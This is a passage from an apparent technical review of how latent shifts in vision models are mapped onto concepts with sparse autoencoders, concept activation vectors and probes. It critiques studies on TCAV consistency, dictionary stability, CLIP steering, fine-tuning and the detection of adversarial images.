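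A final experiment used the SAEs to count active components in 100,000 images. If attacks work through interference, they should activate many components at once. The table shows the average count for clean images and for images attacked with PGD or the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
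| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD nearly tripled the number of active components in the last stage, which fits the interference account. But an SAE may need more components for any activation unlike those it learned from. Counts for random noise would help test this, but Gorton and Lewis don't report any. PGD could also raise the count by making the network extremely confident, if that makes the activations larger and pushes more components above their thresholds. FGSM is hard to fit into either explanation because it added only about 2% in the last stage. Counting components separately for the FGSM images that did and didn't change the prediction would show whether a changed prediction requires extra components.

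## When does the mapping mislead?

Suppose a perturbation changes a classifier's prediction from horse to zebra, and the mapping gives an increase of one unit of stripes. This result may be wrong because the "stripes" direction represents something else, because another combination of concept changes fits the shift just as well, or because no single direction represents stripes. The change in stripes may also have no effect on the prediction. The reconstruction error can be low in all these cases.

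### A direction can stand for more than its name

If a probe's only training examples of stripes are zebras, it may detect zebras instead of stripes, as with the striped photographs that mostly showed clothing. More varied examples would fix this, as long as the network itself separates the two. The network may have only one direction for both if stripes and zebras always occurred together in its training data.

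In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained three networks on different versions of Elements, a dataset of generated images containing objects of known color, shape and texture. In the first version, all combinations were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, "red" and "triangle" always occurred together. The cosine similarity between the concept activation vectors (CAVs) for "red" and "triangle" was not positive in the first network and slightly positive in the second. In the third, it was almost as high as between two CAVs for the same concept.

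The overlap can affect TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers of the first network, but "red" also had high scores in the second. Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the CAVs. They think the second network is unlikely to use red because it correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. But its accuracy shows only that it can classify them without relying on red. Only triangles were red in its training data, so it could still have learned to give red some weight. Comparing the network's scores for striped red squares and striped blue squares would help show whether it did.

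A CAV can also include the absence of other concepts. An object in Elements has only one color, and the CAVs for different colors often have negative cosine similarity to each other, so the CAV for "red" also means "not blue" and "not green". Suppose its weights for red, blue and green are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If a blue object fades to gray and loses one unit of blue, the reading for red rises by 0.5, although nothing in the picture has become redder.

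The problem was harder to notice in a melanoma classifier. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for clinical concepts such as regular and irregular blood vessels. The CAVs were only 50 to 65% accurate when the negative examples were random images. Accuracy rose to 60 to 75% when the negative examples were images that experts had labeled as lacking the feature, but CAVs with opposite meanings were then often the most similar. For example, the CAV for regular vessels had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular vessels, and zero or less with all the others.

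The researchers suspect that the shared negative images caused this similarity. They could well be right, because two difference-of-means directions that share a negative group would have a cosine of about 0.5 even if the three groups of images differed only by chance. But regular and irregular vessels also have something real in common, since both are vessels and the negative images have none. Using images of regular vessels as the negatives would isolate irregularity better.

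The TCAV scores did not reveal the problem. Many were consistent across layers, and irregular features raised the melanoma score, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still reject the scores because they don't trust either set of CAVs to represent the clinical concepts. They recommend checking that the similarities between CAVs match the known relationships between the concepts. Since the choice of examples can change a CAV so much, someone could also manipulate a network's concept explanations to hide what it relies on.

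### The result can depend on the layer and the position

A CAV belongs to one layer, and a CAV for the same concept in another layer may give a different result. Let φ be the part of the network that turns an activation h₁ in an earlier layer into one in a later layer. Nicolson and colleagues call the CAVs v₁ and v₂ consistent if, for every image,

φ(h₁ + v₁) = φ(h₁) + v₂

Concept activation vectors (CAVs) v₁ and v₂ in two layers are consistent if adding v₁ to any activation in the earlier layer adds v₂ to the resulting activation in the later one. This is provably possible only if φ, the function that maps the earlier layer's activations to the later layer's, is a linear function plus a function that repeats exactly each time the activation moves by v₁. Real networks are unlikely to have this form. In a ResNet-50, the CAVs for "striped" in two layers came closer to consistency than random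 CAVs did, but even a vector optimized for consistency left an error.

The inconsistency can change a TCAV result. If J is the matrix of derivatives of φ, a tiny step along v₁ in the earlier layer becomes a step along Jv₁ in the later one. In the later layer, TCAV tests v₂ instead of Jv₁, so the two scores can have opposite signs. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the CAVs for shapes were over 93% accurate in every layer. In the ResNet-50, "striped" raised the scores for tiger and leopard in a late layer, but in the earlier layers these classes appeared not to be sensitive to it.

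Nicolson and colleagues measured how often such conflicts occur by comparing the TCAV scores in each layer with those of random CAVs. Their consistency measure is 1 if the scores in all layers fall on the same side of the random baseline and 0 if half fall on each side. It averaged 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for the ResNet-50 (6 classes and 16 concepts), so on average more than 90% of the layers agreed. However, the measure was 0.5 or less in 23% of cases for Elements and 14% for the ResNet-50, so in these cases at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Someone who tests only one layer can't detect this disagreement, so the researchers recommend testing several.

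In a convolutional network, a CAV can also have different weights at different image positions. If all the striped objects in the examples are on the left, the CAV depends mainly on the left side of the image. Moving a zebra from right to left could then raise the score for stripes without adding any stripes.

A map of the CAV's length at each position can reveal this dependence. In the melanoma classifier, the map for "dark borders" was strong mainly at the top. Randomly flipping the example images made the CAV more accurate but barely evened out the map. Visual-TCAV avoids the problem by averaging its CAV over all positions, but this would work poorly for a concept such as "dark corners", which is partly defined by position.

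### One shift, several descriptions

Even if every direction has the right name, a shift can have several exact descriptions. If stripes are (1, 0) and mane is (0, 1), the shift (1, 1) is one unit of each. It is also √2 units of the direction (1, 1)/√2, which we could call "zebra". If the dictionary includes that direction, minimizing a sparsity penalty gives the "zebra" description, because it uses one entry instead of two and its total amount is 1.41 instead of 2.

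Whether the dictionary includes "zebra" depends on the other shifts and on the number of directions allowed. Suppose 40 shifts change only stripes, 40 change only mane, and 20 change both equally. The table shows how many non-zero entries each dictionary needs to describe all 100 shifts.

| Dictionary | Stripes only | Mane only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, mane | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
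| Stripes, zebra | 40 | 80 | 20 | 140 |
| Stripes, mane, zebra | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

With two directions, sparsity favors stripes and mane. With three, it adds "zebra". A shift that increases both stripes and mane then has a zero in its "stripes" entry, and someone who looked only at that entry would conclude that the stripes hadn't changed. Sparsity can therefore rule out some mixtures, but it doesn't determine how finely to divide the concepts.

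### Do separately trained dictionaries agree?

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured how much a dictionary depends on chance. They trained each method four times on the same activations, changing only the random seed, and paired the directions from different runs to maximize their average cosine. The table shows the resulting average for dictionaries of 2,000 directions trained on DINOv2, and the share of the activations' variance that each method explains.

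| Method | Agreement between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with a penalty on absolute values | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| TopK SAE (keeps only the largest entries) | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU SAE (sets entries below a threshold to zero) | 0.539 | 89.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |

Two sets of 2,000 random directions in DINOv2's 768 dimensions would score only about 0.1, so all the methods find some common structure. Fel and colleagues take a score near 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts return in the next run. But the average could also be near 0.5 if nearly every direction had a mediocre match. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with its counterpart in another run.

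The relaxed archetypal SAE is a proposed remedy. It uses k-means to group the activations into 32,000 clusters and takes the average of each cluster. Every direction in the dictionary must then be a weighted average of these cluster averages, plus a small correction. This seems to combine the agreement of NMF with the accuracy of a TopK SAE.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the agreement comes from the starting point. All archetypal runs begin with the same cluster averages, so their dictionaries are identical before training, whereas ordinary SAEs start from different random directions. The researchers tested this on DINOv2 activations from images of rabbits. Converted to the scale of the table above, agreement was 0.57 for ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts, 0.76 for archetypal SAEs, and 0.93 for ordinary SAEs that started from shared cluster averages.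 The ordinary SAEs with shared starts also explained slightly more variance than the archetypal ones.

Agreement between runs means more if they start far apart and converge on the same dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung ran this test on the language model Pythia-160m, measuring the average distance (one minus the cosine) from each direction to its nearest match in the other run. With random starts, the distance between archetypal SAEs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training, while ordinary SAEs reached 0.17. The archetypal constraint therefore seems to slow convergence, at least in that model. They don't report the same test for DINOv2, and their image data covers a single class, so the constraint may still help in vision models.

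*Archetypal SAE* reports standardizing the activations, but neither its public example nor its code library does so. When the mean activation wasn't subtracted, the cluster averages for DINOv2 had an average pairwise cosine of 0.30, which makes any dictionary close to them look more stable. Subtracting the mean reduced that cosine to about zero.

Fel and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on agreement between runs. They made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, trained SAEs on the activations, and checked whether each object had an entry that detected it. With DINOv2, ordinary SAEs averaged 80 to 81% accuracy and archetypal ones 94 to 95%. Always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80% of the time, depending on the number of objects, so the ordinary SAEs did rather badly. The archetypal result is impressive, but the comparison lacks an ordinary SAE that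 starts from the cluster averages, so the starting point may again explain part of the gain. Each dictionary also had exactly as many entries as there were objects, and nobody knows that number for real photographs.

The description of a shift can vary between training runs even when the dictionary is stable. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the amounts an SAE assigns can differ between runs even when the directions look fairly stable. It therefore counts an SAE as identifiable only if separate training runs on unlimited data would give approximately the same directions and amounts, apart from their order and signs. The best available protection is to map the shift with several dictionaries that started from different random directions and report only the changes that appear in most of them. This can reveal results that depend on a particular training run,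 but not errors common to all the dictionaries.

### Concepts that occupy regions

More fundamentally, a concept may have no single direction. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a capsule to the region that a concept's activations occupy. The capsule has a central axis, a maximum angle from that axis, and limits on the activation's length. The axis is the average direction of the example activations, and the angle and length limits are just wide enough to include every example.

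Researchers fitted capsules to 1,000 visual concepts in several vision and vision-language models, using 50 images per concept and testing on 50 more. Across all the models they tested, including language models with text concepts, the capsules contained an average of 94.3% of the new examples.

This figure provides almost no evidence about concepts, because 50 images chosen at random would give nearly the same result. A new image from the same source as the first 50 is equally likely to take any rank among the 51. It therefore has about a 1 in 51 chance of being farthest from the axis and a 2 in 51 chance of having the longest or shortest activation, so about 94% of new images should fall inside the capsule, whatever they show.

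A better test is whether the capsule excludes images without the concept. Tang and colleagues take the share of images with the concept that fall inside the capsule and divide it by the sum of that share and the share of images without the concept that fall inside. A score of 0.5 means no separation. For visual concepts, the average score ranged from 0.503 to 0.551, depending on the model and component. A capsule scoring 0.551 contains roughly three-quarters of the images without the concept, and one scoring 0.503 contains more than 90% of them. The score was 0.786 for groups of related words in one language model, so the measure can detect separation.

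The failure to separate visual concepts comes partly from the method. A single unusual example can widen the capsule, and a photograph of a striped shirt also contains a person, a room and other things. A wide region also does not rule out a concept direction. Even if adding stripes always moved the activation by the same vector, striped images would still be scattered because they differ in other ways.

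At layer 12 of a CLIP model, the distances of striped images from the "stripes" axis fell into two groups with a gap between them. Tang and colleagues conclude that the concept has two clusters. But images equally far from the axis can lie in different directions, so the farther group may not be a single cluster. Still, if zebras and striped shirts occupied separate regions, an average "striped" direction might describe neither well. That would fit the earlier finding that concept directions often fail to carry over between kinds of image.

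*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proposes a different geometry for DINOv2, based partly on how the network works. An attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different patches, outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the network adds the outputs of its heads. An activation could therefore be a sum of several mixtures, such as one of animals, one of colors and one of textures. A brown, fluffy rabbit would be near the "rabbit" corner of the first, the "brown" corner of the second and the "fluffy" corner of the third. The set of all such sums is called a Minkowski sum, and a concept would be a region of this set instead of a direction.

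On this account, there is no single direction for "more rabbit". If "rabbit", "dog" and "cat" are the corners of an equilateral triangle, the shifts from dog to rabbit and from cat to rabbit have a cosine of only 0.5. The shift also has a limit, because an activation already at the "rabbit" corner can't become more rabbit-like without leaving the triangle.

The evidence for this geometry is indirect. The study found that the learned directions include opposite pairs, that information about a patch's position is compressed into two dimensions, and that activations still form connected neighborhoods after that information is removed. The opposite pairs fit a simpler account at least as well, since two such directions can be the ends of one straight axis, such as dark to light. But they complicate reading an SAE. Because its entries can't be negative, a single change from dark to light would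 appear as a decrease in one entry and an increase in another.

Directions can still be useful even if concepts occupy curved or bounded regions, because a short step along a curve is almost straight. The description of a shift then has to include its starting point, as in "rabbit instead of dog" or "stripes added to a plain shirt". This is less convenient than having one direction per concept, but we can test the description by measuring the shift in new images with the same starting point.

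### Strong activation, weak effect

A large change in the activation can also have little effect on the output, as the toy example with grass showed. But several popular methods choose and name neurons or components by how strongly they respond. Shi and colleagues call this the activation-magnitude assumption and argue that even a negative activation can support a prediction.

Their results for single neurons show that activation strength can be a poor guide. Removing the five most active neurons for each class in a ResNet-50 lowered accuracy by 9.0 points, about half as much as removing the five that MICLIP chose by meaning. In CLIP, both doubling and removing the most active neurons lowered accuracy, as reported earlier. Those neurons clearly affect the output, but their strength doesn't show whether more activation helps or hurts.

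For SAE components, the evidence against relying on activation strength is much weaker. In the ResNet-50, removing the five most active components lowered accuracy by 12.0 points, slightly more than removing MICLIP's choices did. Doubling them raised accuracy by 4.3 points, compared with 3.9 for MICLIP's choices. Strong activation is therefore a reasonable way to choose SAE components for further testing, but it can't replace that testing.

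Some components respond strongly to something other than the content of their own patch. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) tested for this with two crops of the same image, one shifted by a single patch in each direction. The crops share a large area of identical pixels, but the patches in that area have different positions and slightly different surroundings in each crop. For each SAE component, they compared the two maps of its activity over the shared area. The contextual dependency score is the average distance that activity would have to move to turn one map into the other, as a fraction of the area's diagonal. They average this score over the five images that activate the component most strongly.

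Most components stayed in place, but a substantial minority moved, scoring above a threshold that ranged from 0.13 to 0.20 depending on the model. Ro and colleagues removed each group in turn from the activations and trained a new linear classifier on what was left. The table shows the size of the context-dependent group and the classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet.

| CLIP model | Context-dependent share | All components | Context-dependent removed | Local removed |
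|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 29% | 74.8% | 75.5% | 64.9% |
| L/14 | 15% | 80.8% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| L/14, larger images | 32% | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.9% |

Removing the context-dependent components raised accuracy slightly in all three models, even though some of these components can be extremely active. In the B/16 model, their average activation as a group was 83.5 on a few "outlier" patches, which have unusually long activation vectors, and only 1.7 elsewhere. The local components matter much more for labeling each part of a scene. Removing them from this model reduced the overlap between predicted and correct areas from 25.9% to 11.7%.

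The context-dependent components may still be important. Each new classifier could adapt to what was left, so the test shows which information is still available, not what CLIP's own output depends on. The local group is also two to six times as large as the other, and Ro and colleagues don't compare it with random groups of the same size. In the model with larger images, removing either group helped, which suggests that much of the information is in both.

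Movement between patches is a serious problem when mapping latent shifts onto changes of concept. If a slight change to an image moves a context-dependent component from one patch to another, a patch-by-patch comparison will show a large decrease in one patch and a large increase in the other, even if the content is the same. Summing the component's activity over all patches removes much of this false change. We can also measure how much each component changes when the crop moves by one patch, and ignore any change in the altered image that isn't clearly larger.

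### Edits that use a dormant pathway

Imposing part of a shift can also mislead, because later layers may respond to a combination of values that no image produces. Makelov and colleagues (2023) described this problem in language models, and a small example shows how it could affect an image classifier.

Suppose an activation has three entries. The first rises with stripes, but the later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for every natural image, but changing it would affect the later layers. The third rises when a tail appears. The margin of zebra over horse is the sum of the second and third entries, minus 0.5. Altering an image changes the activation from (−1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 1), and the tail changes the prediction from horse to zebra.

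Suppose someone uses (1, 1, 0)/√2 as the direction for stripes. This direction detects stripes perfectly in natural images, because the second entry is always 0 and can't affect the reading. The part of the shift along this direction is (1, 1, 0).

| Added to the original activation | Result | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, 0) | −0.5 | Horse |
| The whole shift | (1, 0, 1) | +0.5 | Zebra |
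| Only the "stripes" part | (0, 1, 0) | +0.5 | Zebra |
| Everything except the "stripes" part | (0, −1, 1) | −0.5 | Horse |

The "stripes" part appears both sufficient and necessary, yet stripes have no effect on this classifier in any natural image. The edit works only because it changes the dormant second entry. A smaller step doesn't solve the problem, since the margin still rises in proportion to the step. A TCAV sensitivity would also be positive.

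We can detect the error here by comparing the edited activations with natural ones, because the second entry is 1 or −1 when it should be 0. In a real layer, the dormant direction may be spread over many neurons, so checking each neuron's range may not reveal the error. A stronger test is to change the stripes in the image and see whether the margin moves, which it would not in this example.

Choosing directions close to the data also helps. Fel and colleagues, citing Makelov and colleagues, warn that a direction unrelated to the data may not activate any meaningful mechanism. They score how far dictionary directions are from real activations. For DINOv2, the score was 0.551 for a TopK SAE and 0.060 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. This advantage doesn't depend on the dispute over stability. In the example, every average of natural activations has a 0 in the second entry, so a strictly archetypal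 dictionary could not contain the misleading direction. But even natural directions can produce an unnatural activation if an edit adds "rabbit" at full strength to an image that is already entirely "dog".

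## What has the mapping been used for?

Some uses of the mapping work even if the directions are named wrongly. A program that flags attacked images needs directions that respond to attacks, even if they don't match any concept a person could name. But making a classifier ignore hair color requires a direction that really stands for hair color. Most of the practical results so far are good, though simpler methods that ignore concepts often do nearly as well.

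### Comparing a network before and after training

Further training changes the activation a network produces for the same image. The difference between the old and new activations is a latent shift, and mapping it onto concepts should show what the network learned.

Lim, Choi and colleagues made this comparison for CLIP in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (2024). They trained PatchSAE, which has 49,152 components, on activations from the 11th of CLIP's 12 layers. They compared the original CLIP with a version adapted using MaPLe, which adds trainable tokens to the image and text encoders without changing CLIP's weights. For each class in 11 datasets, they counted the image patches that activated each component before and after adaptation, then compared the most active components.

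Adaptation hardly changed which components ranked highly. On a dataset of flowers, it raised accuracy on the training classes from 56.3% to 88.1%, but an average of about 11 components per class ranked highly both before and after, and only 0.01 moved from a low rank to a high one. The average number of newly prominent components per class was at most 0.24 in nine of the datasets, but it was 1.7 for textures and 4.1 for the satellite images of EuroSAT. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly links existing concepts to the classes in new ways.

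This is plausible, but MaPLe could produce the same result by changing mainly the text encoder. CLIP's text encoder supplies the class vectors w_k, so training can change the margin (w_k − w_j) · h without changing h much. Pairing the original image encoder with the adapted text encoder would show how much of the gain comes from the text encoder.

Another of their experiments includes the random control that the MICLIP results lacked. Removing each class's most active components sharply reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, while removing the same number of random components had little effect until many were removed. The most active components therefore matter to the output. Comparing the two models requires only that the components mean the same thing in both, even if their names are wrong.

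In four of the 11 datasets, adaptation also reduced accuracy on classes left out of the training. For example, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 55.8% on EuroSAT and from 66.5% to 60.6% on car models.

The results are very different when training changes CLIP's weights. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) applied an SAE trained on the original CLIP to a version fine-tuned conventionally on ImageNet. Only 19% of the active components were the same as before. The SAE's reconstruction error was 1.28 times the variance of the activations, worse than always guessing the average activation.

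Fine-tuning reportedly erased about 80% of the concepts, but the old dictionary would also fail if every concept direction had only rotated. A similarity measure that ignores rotations fell from 1 to 0.40, so more than a rotation took place. However, that measure also falls when some directions stretch more than others, which needn't erase any concepts. Training new probes for named concepts on the fine-tuned network would be a better test.

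### Shift vectors for a fine-tuned model

Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, tried to reproduce the effect of fine-tuning by adding vectors to the original model's concepts. They used LLaVA, a language model that receives images through a CLIP encoder, and fine-tuned it on descriptions of places, colors or sentiments. The procedure has four steps:

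1. Collect the original model's activations for images whose captions contain a certain word, such as "bus".
2. Group them into 20 clusters with k-means, and treat each cluster's center u_k as a concept. The words that the model's output layer associates most strongly with u_k serve as its name.
3. Run the same images through the fine-tuned model, and average the latent shifts within each cluster to get a shift vector Δ_k.
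4. Add the shift vector to the original center, and compare the words for u_k + Δ_k with those for the matching center in the fine-tuned model.

In most cases, the shifted center shared more words with the fine-tuned center than the original center did. Khayatan and colleagues take this as evidence that shift vectors can recover the fine-tuned concepts from the original model.

Much of this follows from the arithmetic. A k-means center is the average of the activations in its cluster. If a_m and b_m are the activations of image m in the original and fine-tuned models, then

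u_k + Δ_k = average of a_m + average of (b_m − a_m) = average of b_m

The shifted center is therefore just the fine-tuned model's average activation for the same images. It will resemble a fine-tuned center whenever fine-tuning keeps a cluster's images roughly together. Computing Δ_k from half of the images and testing it on the other half would be more informative.

A second, more practical result is that recovery was better when the shifts of individual images pointed in nearly the same direction as their average. This correlation was statistically significant for all three kinds of fine-tuning, so the cosines between the individual shifts and their average are worth checking before summarizing many shifts by one vector. The shift vectors don't depend on names, although the recovery test compares words.

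### Does training on corrupted images change the concepts?

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, asked whether a more robust network represents images differently. Despite the title, they used no adversarial attacks. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on 10,000 blurred or noisy ImageNet images and tested it on 1,000 new ones.

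Fine-tuning on blurred images raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to between 72.5% and 75.3%, depending on the strength of the blur in training. It hardly changed accuracy on noisy images, and fine-tuning on noisy images hardly changed accuracy on blurred ones. Accuracy on clean images stayed about the same.

Gao and colleagues then trained SAEs on the next-to-last layer of the original network and of the network trained on the strongest blur. They measured the cosine similarity between the SAE activations for each patch and those for its blurred counterpart. The two networks had nearly identical distributions of cosines. Gao and colleagues suggest that the gain in robustness may not come from a fundamental change in the learned representations.

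The test could easily miss such a change. Two networks can have the same distribution of cosines but use different components, and each network had its own SAE, so there was no direct way to match components between them. The comparison also used patches, whereas the network makes its prediction from the CLS token. Something must have changed in that token, because the correct class emerged in earlier layers after fine-tuning. A single dictionary for both networks, applied to the CLS token, would give a clearer answer. Its components would need names only if someone wanted to say which concepts had become less sensitive to blur.

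### Removing shortcuts with rules about concepts

Ordinary adversarial training changes images until the model predicts the wrong class. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, instead attack rules that connect concepts to classes, such as the rules that anything red and octagonal is a stop sign and that nothing is a stop sign unless it is octagonal.

Linear probes on the hidden layers estimate the concepts, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack combines these readings with the class score using fuzzy logic, in which "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts a value from 1. If r, o and s are the values for red, octagonal and stop sign, the first rule means "not both red and octagonal, or a stop sign", and its truth value is

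max(1 − min(r, o), s)

With r = 0.9, o = 0.8 and s = 0.95, the value is 0.95. PGD then changes the pixels to lower it. If the attack reduces s to 0.1 without changing the concepts, as in an ordinary misclassification, the value falls to 0.2. The second rule has the value max(o, 1 − s), so an attack can also break it by lowering the probe's octagon score while the network still predicts a stop sign.

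Finally, Dankworth and colleagues retrained the network on a mixture of clean and attacked images, keeping the probes fixed. To test whether this removes shortcuts, they pasted a small colored rectangle into photographs of traffic signs, with a different one for each class. As a control, they also trained networks on images altered to make the rules hold more strongly. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. The last two columns give results on images attacked with ordinary PGD.

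| Network | No retraining | Trained with PGD | Trained with rule attacks | Trained with reversed rule attacks | Under attack, PGD training | Under attack, rule training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 | 0.890 | 0.849 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.909 | 0.794 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 | 0.659 | 0.645 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 0.676 |
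| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.943 | 0.937 |

Retraining helped every network that had done badly, but ordinary PGD accounts for nearly all of the gain. Rule attacks added at most 0.02, and the reversed attacks did about as well as PGD. The comparison also lacks networks retrained for the same time on clean images alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on attacks at all.

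Training with the rule attacks did not lower scores on unattacked traffic signs. On images attacked with PGD, however, the vision transformer scored 0.21 lower than after PGD training, and M3 scored 0.12 lower. Training was also less stable for VGG-16 on handwritten digits. Some runs failed to converge, and the average score fell from 0.992 before retraining to 0.913, compared with 0.986 after PGD training.

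This use depends on correct names more than any other in this section, since a rule about octagons makes no sense if the probe detects something else. A rule may also hold at one layer and fail at another, because early and late probes for the same concept can disagree. Retraining may also move the concept directions away from the probes, which are kept fixed. But the reversed attacks use the same probes for the opposite purpose and work nearly as well, so correct names can explain only a small part of the improvement.

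Dankworth and colleagues also warn that a network can satisfy a rule for the wrong reason. If its probe never detects an octagon, the rule about red octagons always holds, even when the network uses only the colored rectangle. A more direct test, like the one with the traffic light, would be to paste one class's rectangle onto another class's sign and see whether the prediction changes.

### Steering CLIP

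We can also change a network's behavior by editing its activations while it runs. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how precisely single SAE components can steer CLIP's output. They set one component to a chosen strength in every patch, then compared the probabilities CLIP gave to about 5,000 words before and after the edit. A component's steerability is the sum of the squared changes in these probabilities, averaged over images. It is close to 1 if the edit moves nearly all the probability to one word, and close to 1/n if it spreads it evenly over n words.

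With a threshold of 0.1, or about ten words, 1,322 of 12,000 components in layer 11 were steerable. About 100 could move all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon" for a dragon component. Other components had almost no effect or raised the probability of hundreds of unrelated words.

Individual neurons were about as likely to be steerable as the SAE's components, but there are far fewer of them. In a sample of a quarter of each, some 12,000 components could promote about 550 words, and 192 of the layer's 768 neurons could promote about 50. Per direction, the neurons did better, with one word for every four neurons against one for every 22 components. The SAE's advantage is having more directions, which is still useful to someone looking for a way to control a particular concept.

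Joseph and colleagues used a strength of 150 in these tests because larger values had no further effect. They acknowledge that the edited activation at such a strength may be unlike any that an image produces. A component that forces the output to "dragon" at that strength isn't necessarily what CLIP uses to recognize dragons. A highly steerable component also doesn't necessarily have a single meaning, because it could promote two unrelated words equally.

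They then suppressed selected components in three tasks where CLIP tends to rely on the wrong evidence. In photographs of celebrities, they suppressed the components for blond hair to improve gender classification. In pictures of birds, they suppressed those for the land or water in the background. In images with a misleading word written on them, such as "tiger", they suppressed those that respond to text. Performance improved in all three tasks, most strongly when they edited the middle layers, and their method beat earlier defenses against misleading text.

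These tasks require components that match the unwanted property, so correct names matter more here than in the comparisons of networks. Better accuracy doesn't prove that a name is right, though, because suppressing something that usually occurs with blond hair could also improve it. To check for side effects, we would also have to measure accuracy on tasks that depend on the suppressed property, such as recognizing hair color.

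Steering can also work without identifying what each component stands for. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a method that trains an SAE on each dataset and edits CLIP's CLS activation through the SAE's most active components, without using labels. This improved accuracy on all three test datasets in a larger CLIP model, although by less than in a smaller one. Because the method doesn't depend on knowing what the components mean, these gains are evidence that the directions are useful, but not that a mapping to concepts is correct.

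### Keeping fine-tuning within the dictionary

Suppressing a component changes one behavior at a time. Morelli and colleagues instead use the whole dictionary to control what CLIP learns during fine-tuning. For each training image, they compute the shift Δh between the original and fine-tuned activations, along with the change Δz in the SAE's list of amounts. They add two penalties to the usual classification loss. The first is

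‖Δh − W_dΔz‖²

where W_d is the SAE's decoder. This is the squared length of the residual. The second penalty applies to components that are active in the fine-tuned network but were inactive for the same image in the original. CLIP is therefore encouraged to strengthen or weaken the components it already uses for an image instead of adding new ones.

The original CLIP classified a pirate ship as a schooner. Its strongest component was for schooners, and its second strongest was for pirate ships. After fine-tuning with the penalties, the pirate ship component was strongest, followed by the schooner component, and the model classified the ship correctly.

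The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning and with a much simpler penalty on ‖Δh‖², which needs no dictionary. The networks in the last three rows were all trained on ImageNet. The third column averages results on four altered or harder versions of ImageNet, including sketches. The fourth averages results on four other datasets, which test for side effects on classes not included in that training.

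| Training | ImageNet | Altered versions | Other datasets | Active components preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 68.3% | 59.5% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 83.1% | 19% |
| Penalty on the shift's length | 82.8% | 64.5% | 87.8% | 67% |
| SAE penalties | 82.9% | 64.6% | 87.8% | 78% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the other datasets by 3.6 points, and the SAE penalties turned this into a gain of 1.1. But the simpler penalty did the same, and a version that used PCA directions also scored 64.5% on the altered images. Morelli and colleagues call the improvement over these alternatives marginal and say the main advantage is control over which components change.

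The SAE had a clearer lead on photographs of animals taken by automatic cameras in new locations, where its F1 score was 38.1 out of 100, against 34.7 for the simpler penalty. The original CLIP scored only 11.0 there, so the network had to change a lot, and a penalty on every change may have held it back. The SAE result had a standard deviation of 1.6 between runs, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

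The choice of dictionary can matter more than the choice of penalty. On one set of difficult photographs, accuracy was 52.6% when the SAE used 16 active components per image but 46.3% when it used 32. The simpler penalty reached 52.4%. The researchers didn't retune the penalty strengths for the SAE with 32, so it might be able to do better.

During training, the method needs directions that together describe the original activations well. Naming them is useful only afterward, to explain cases such as the pirate ship.

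### Detecting attacked images

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses SAE components to detect attacks on models that describe images in words. The method, SAEgis, places an SAE with 32,768 components inside such a model, Qwen2.5-VL. It then ranks the components using 800 clean images and 100 attacked ones. For an image x, component i gets the score

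score_i(x) = (largest activation in any patch) × log(1 + number of patches where it is active)

The logarithm keeps weak but widespread activity from dominating the score. With natural logarithms, a component that peaks at 2 and is active in 50 patches scores 7.9, about the same as one that peaks at 4 and is active in only six. A component's rank depends on its average score on attacked images minus its average score on clean ones.

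SAEgis keeps the top 256 components. For a new image, it counts how many of them are active in the average patch and raises an alarm if the count is above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that 2% of a separate set of clean images would exceed it.

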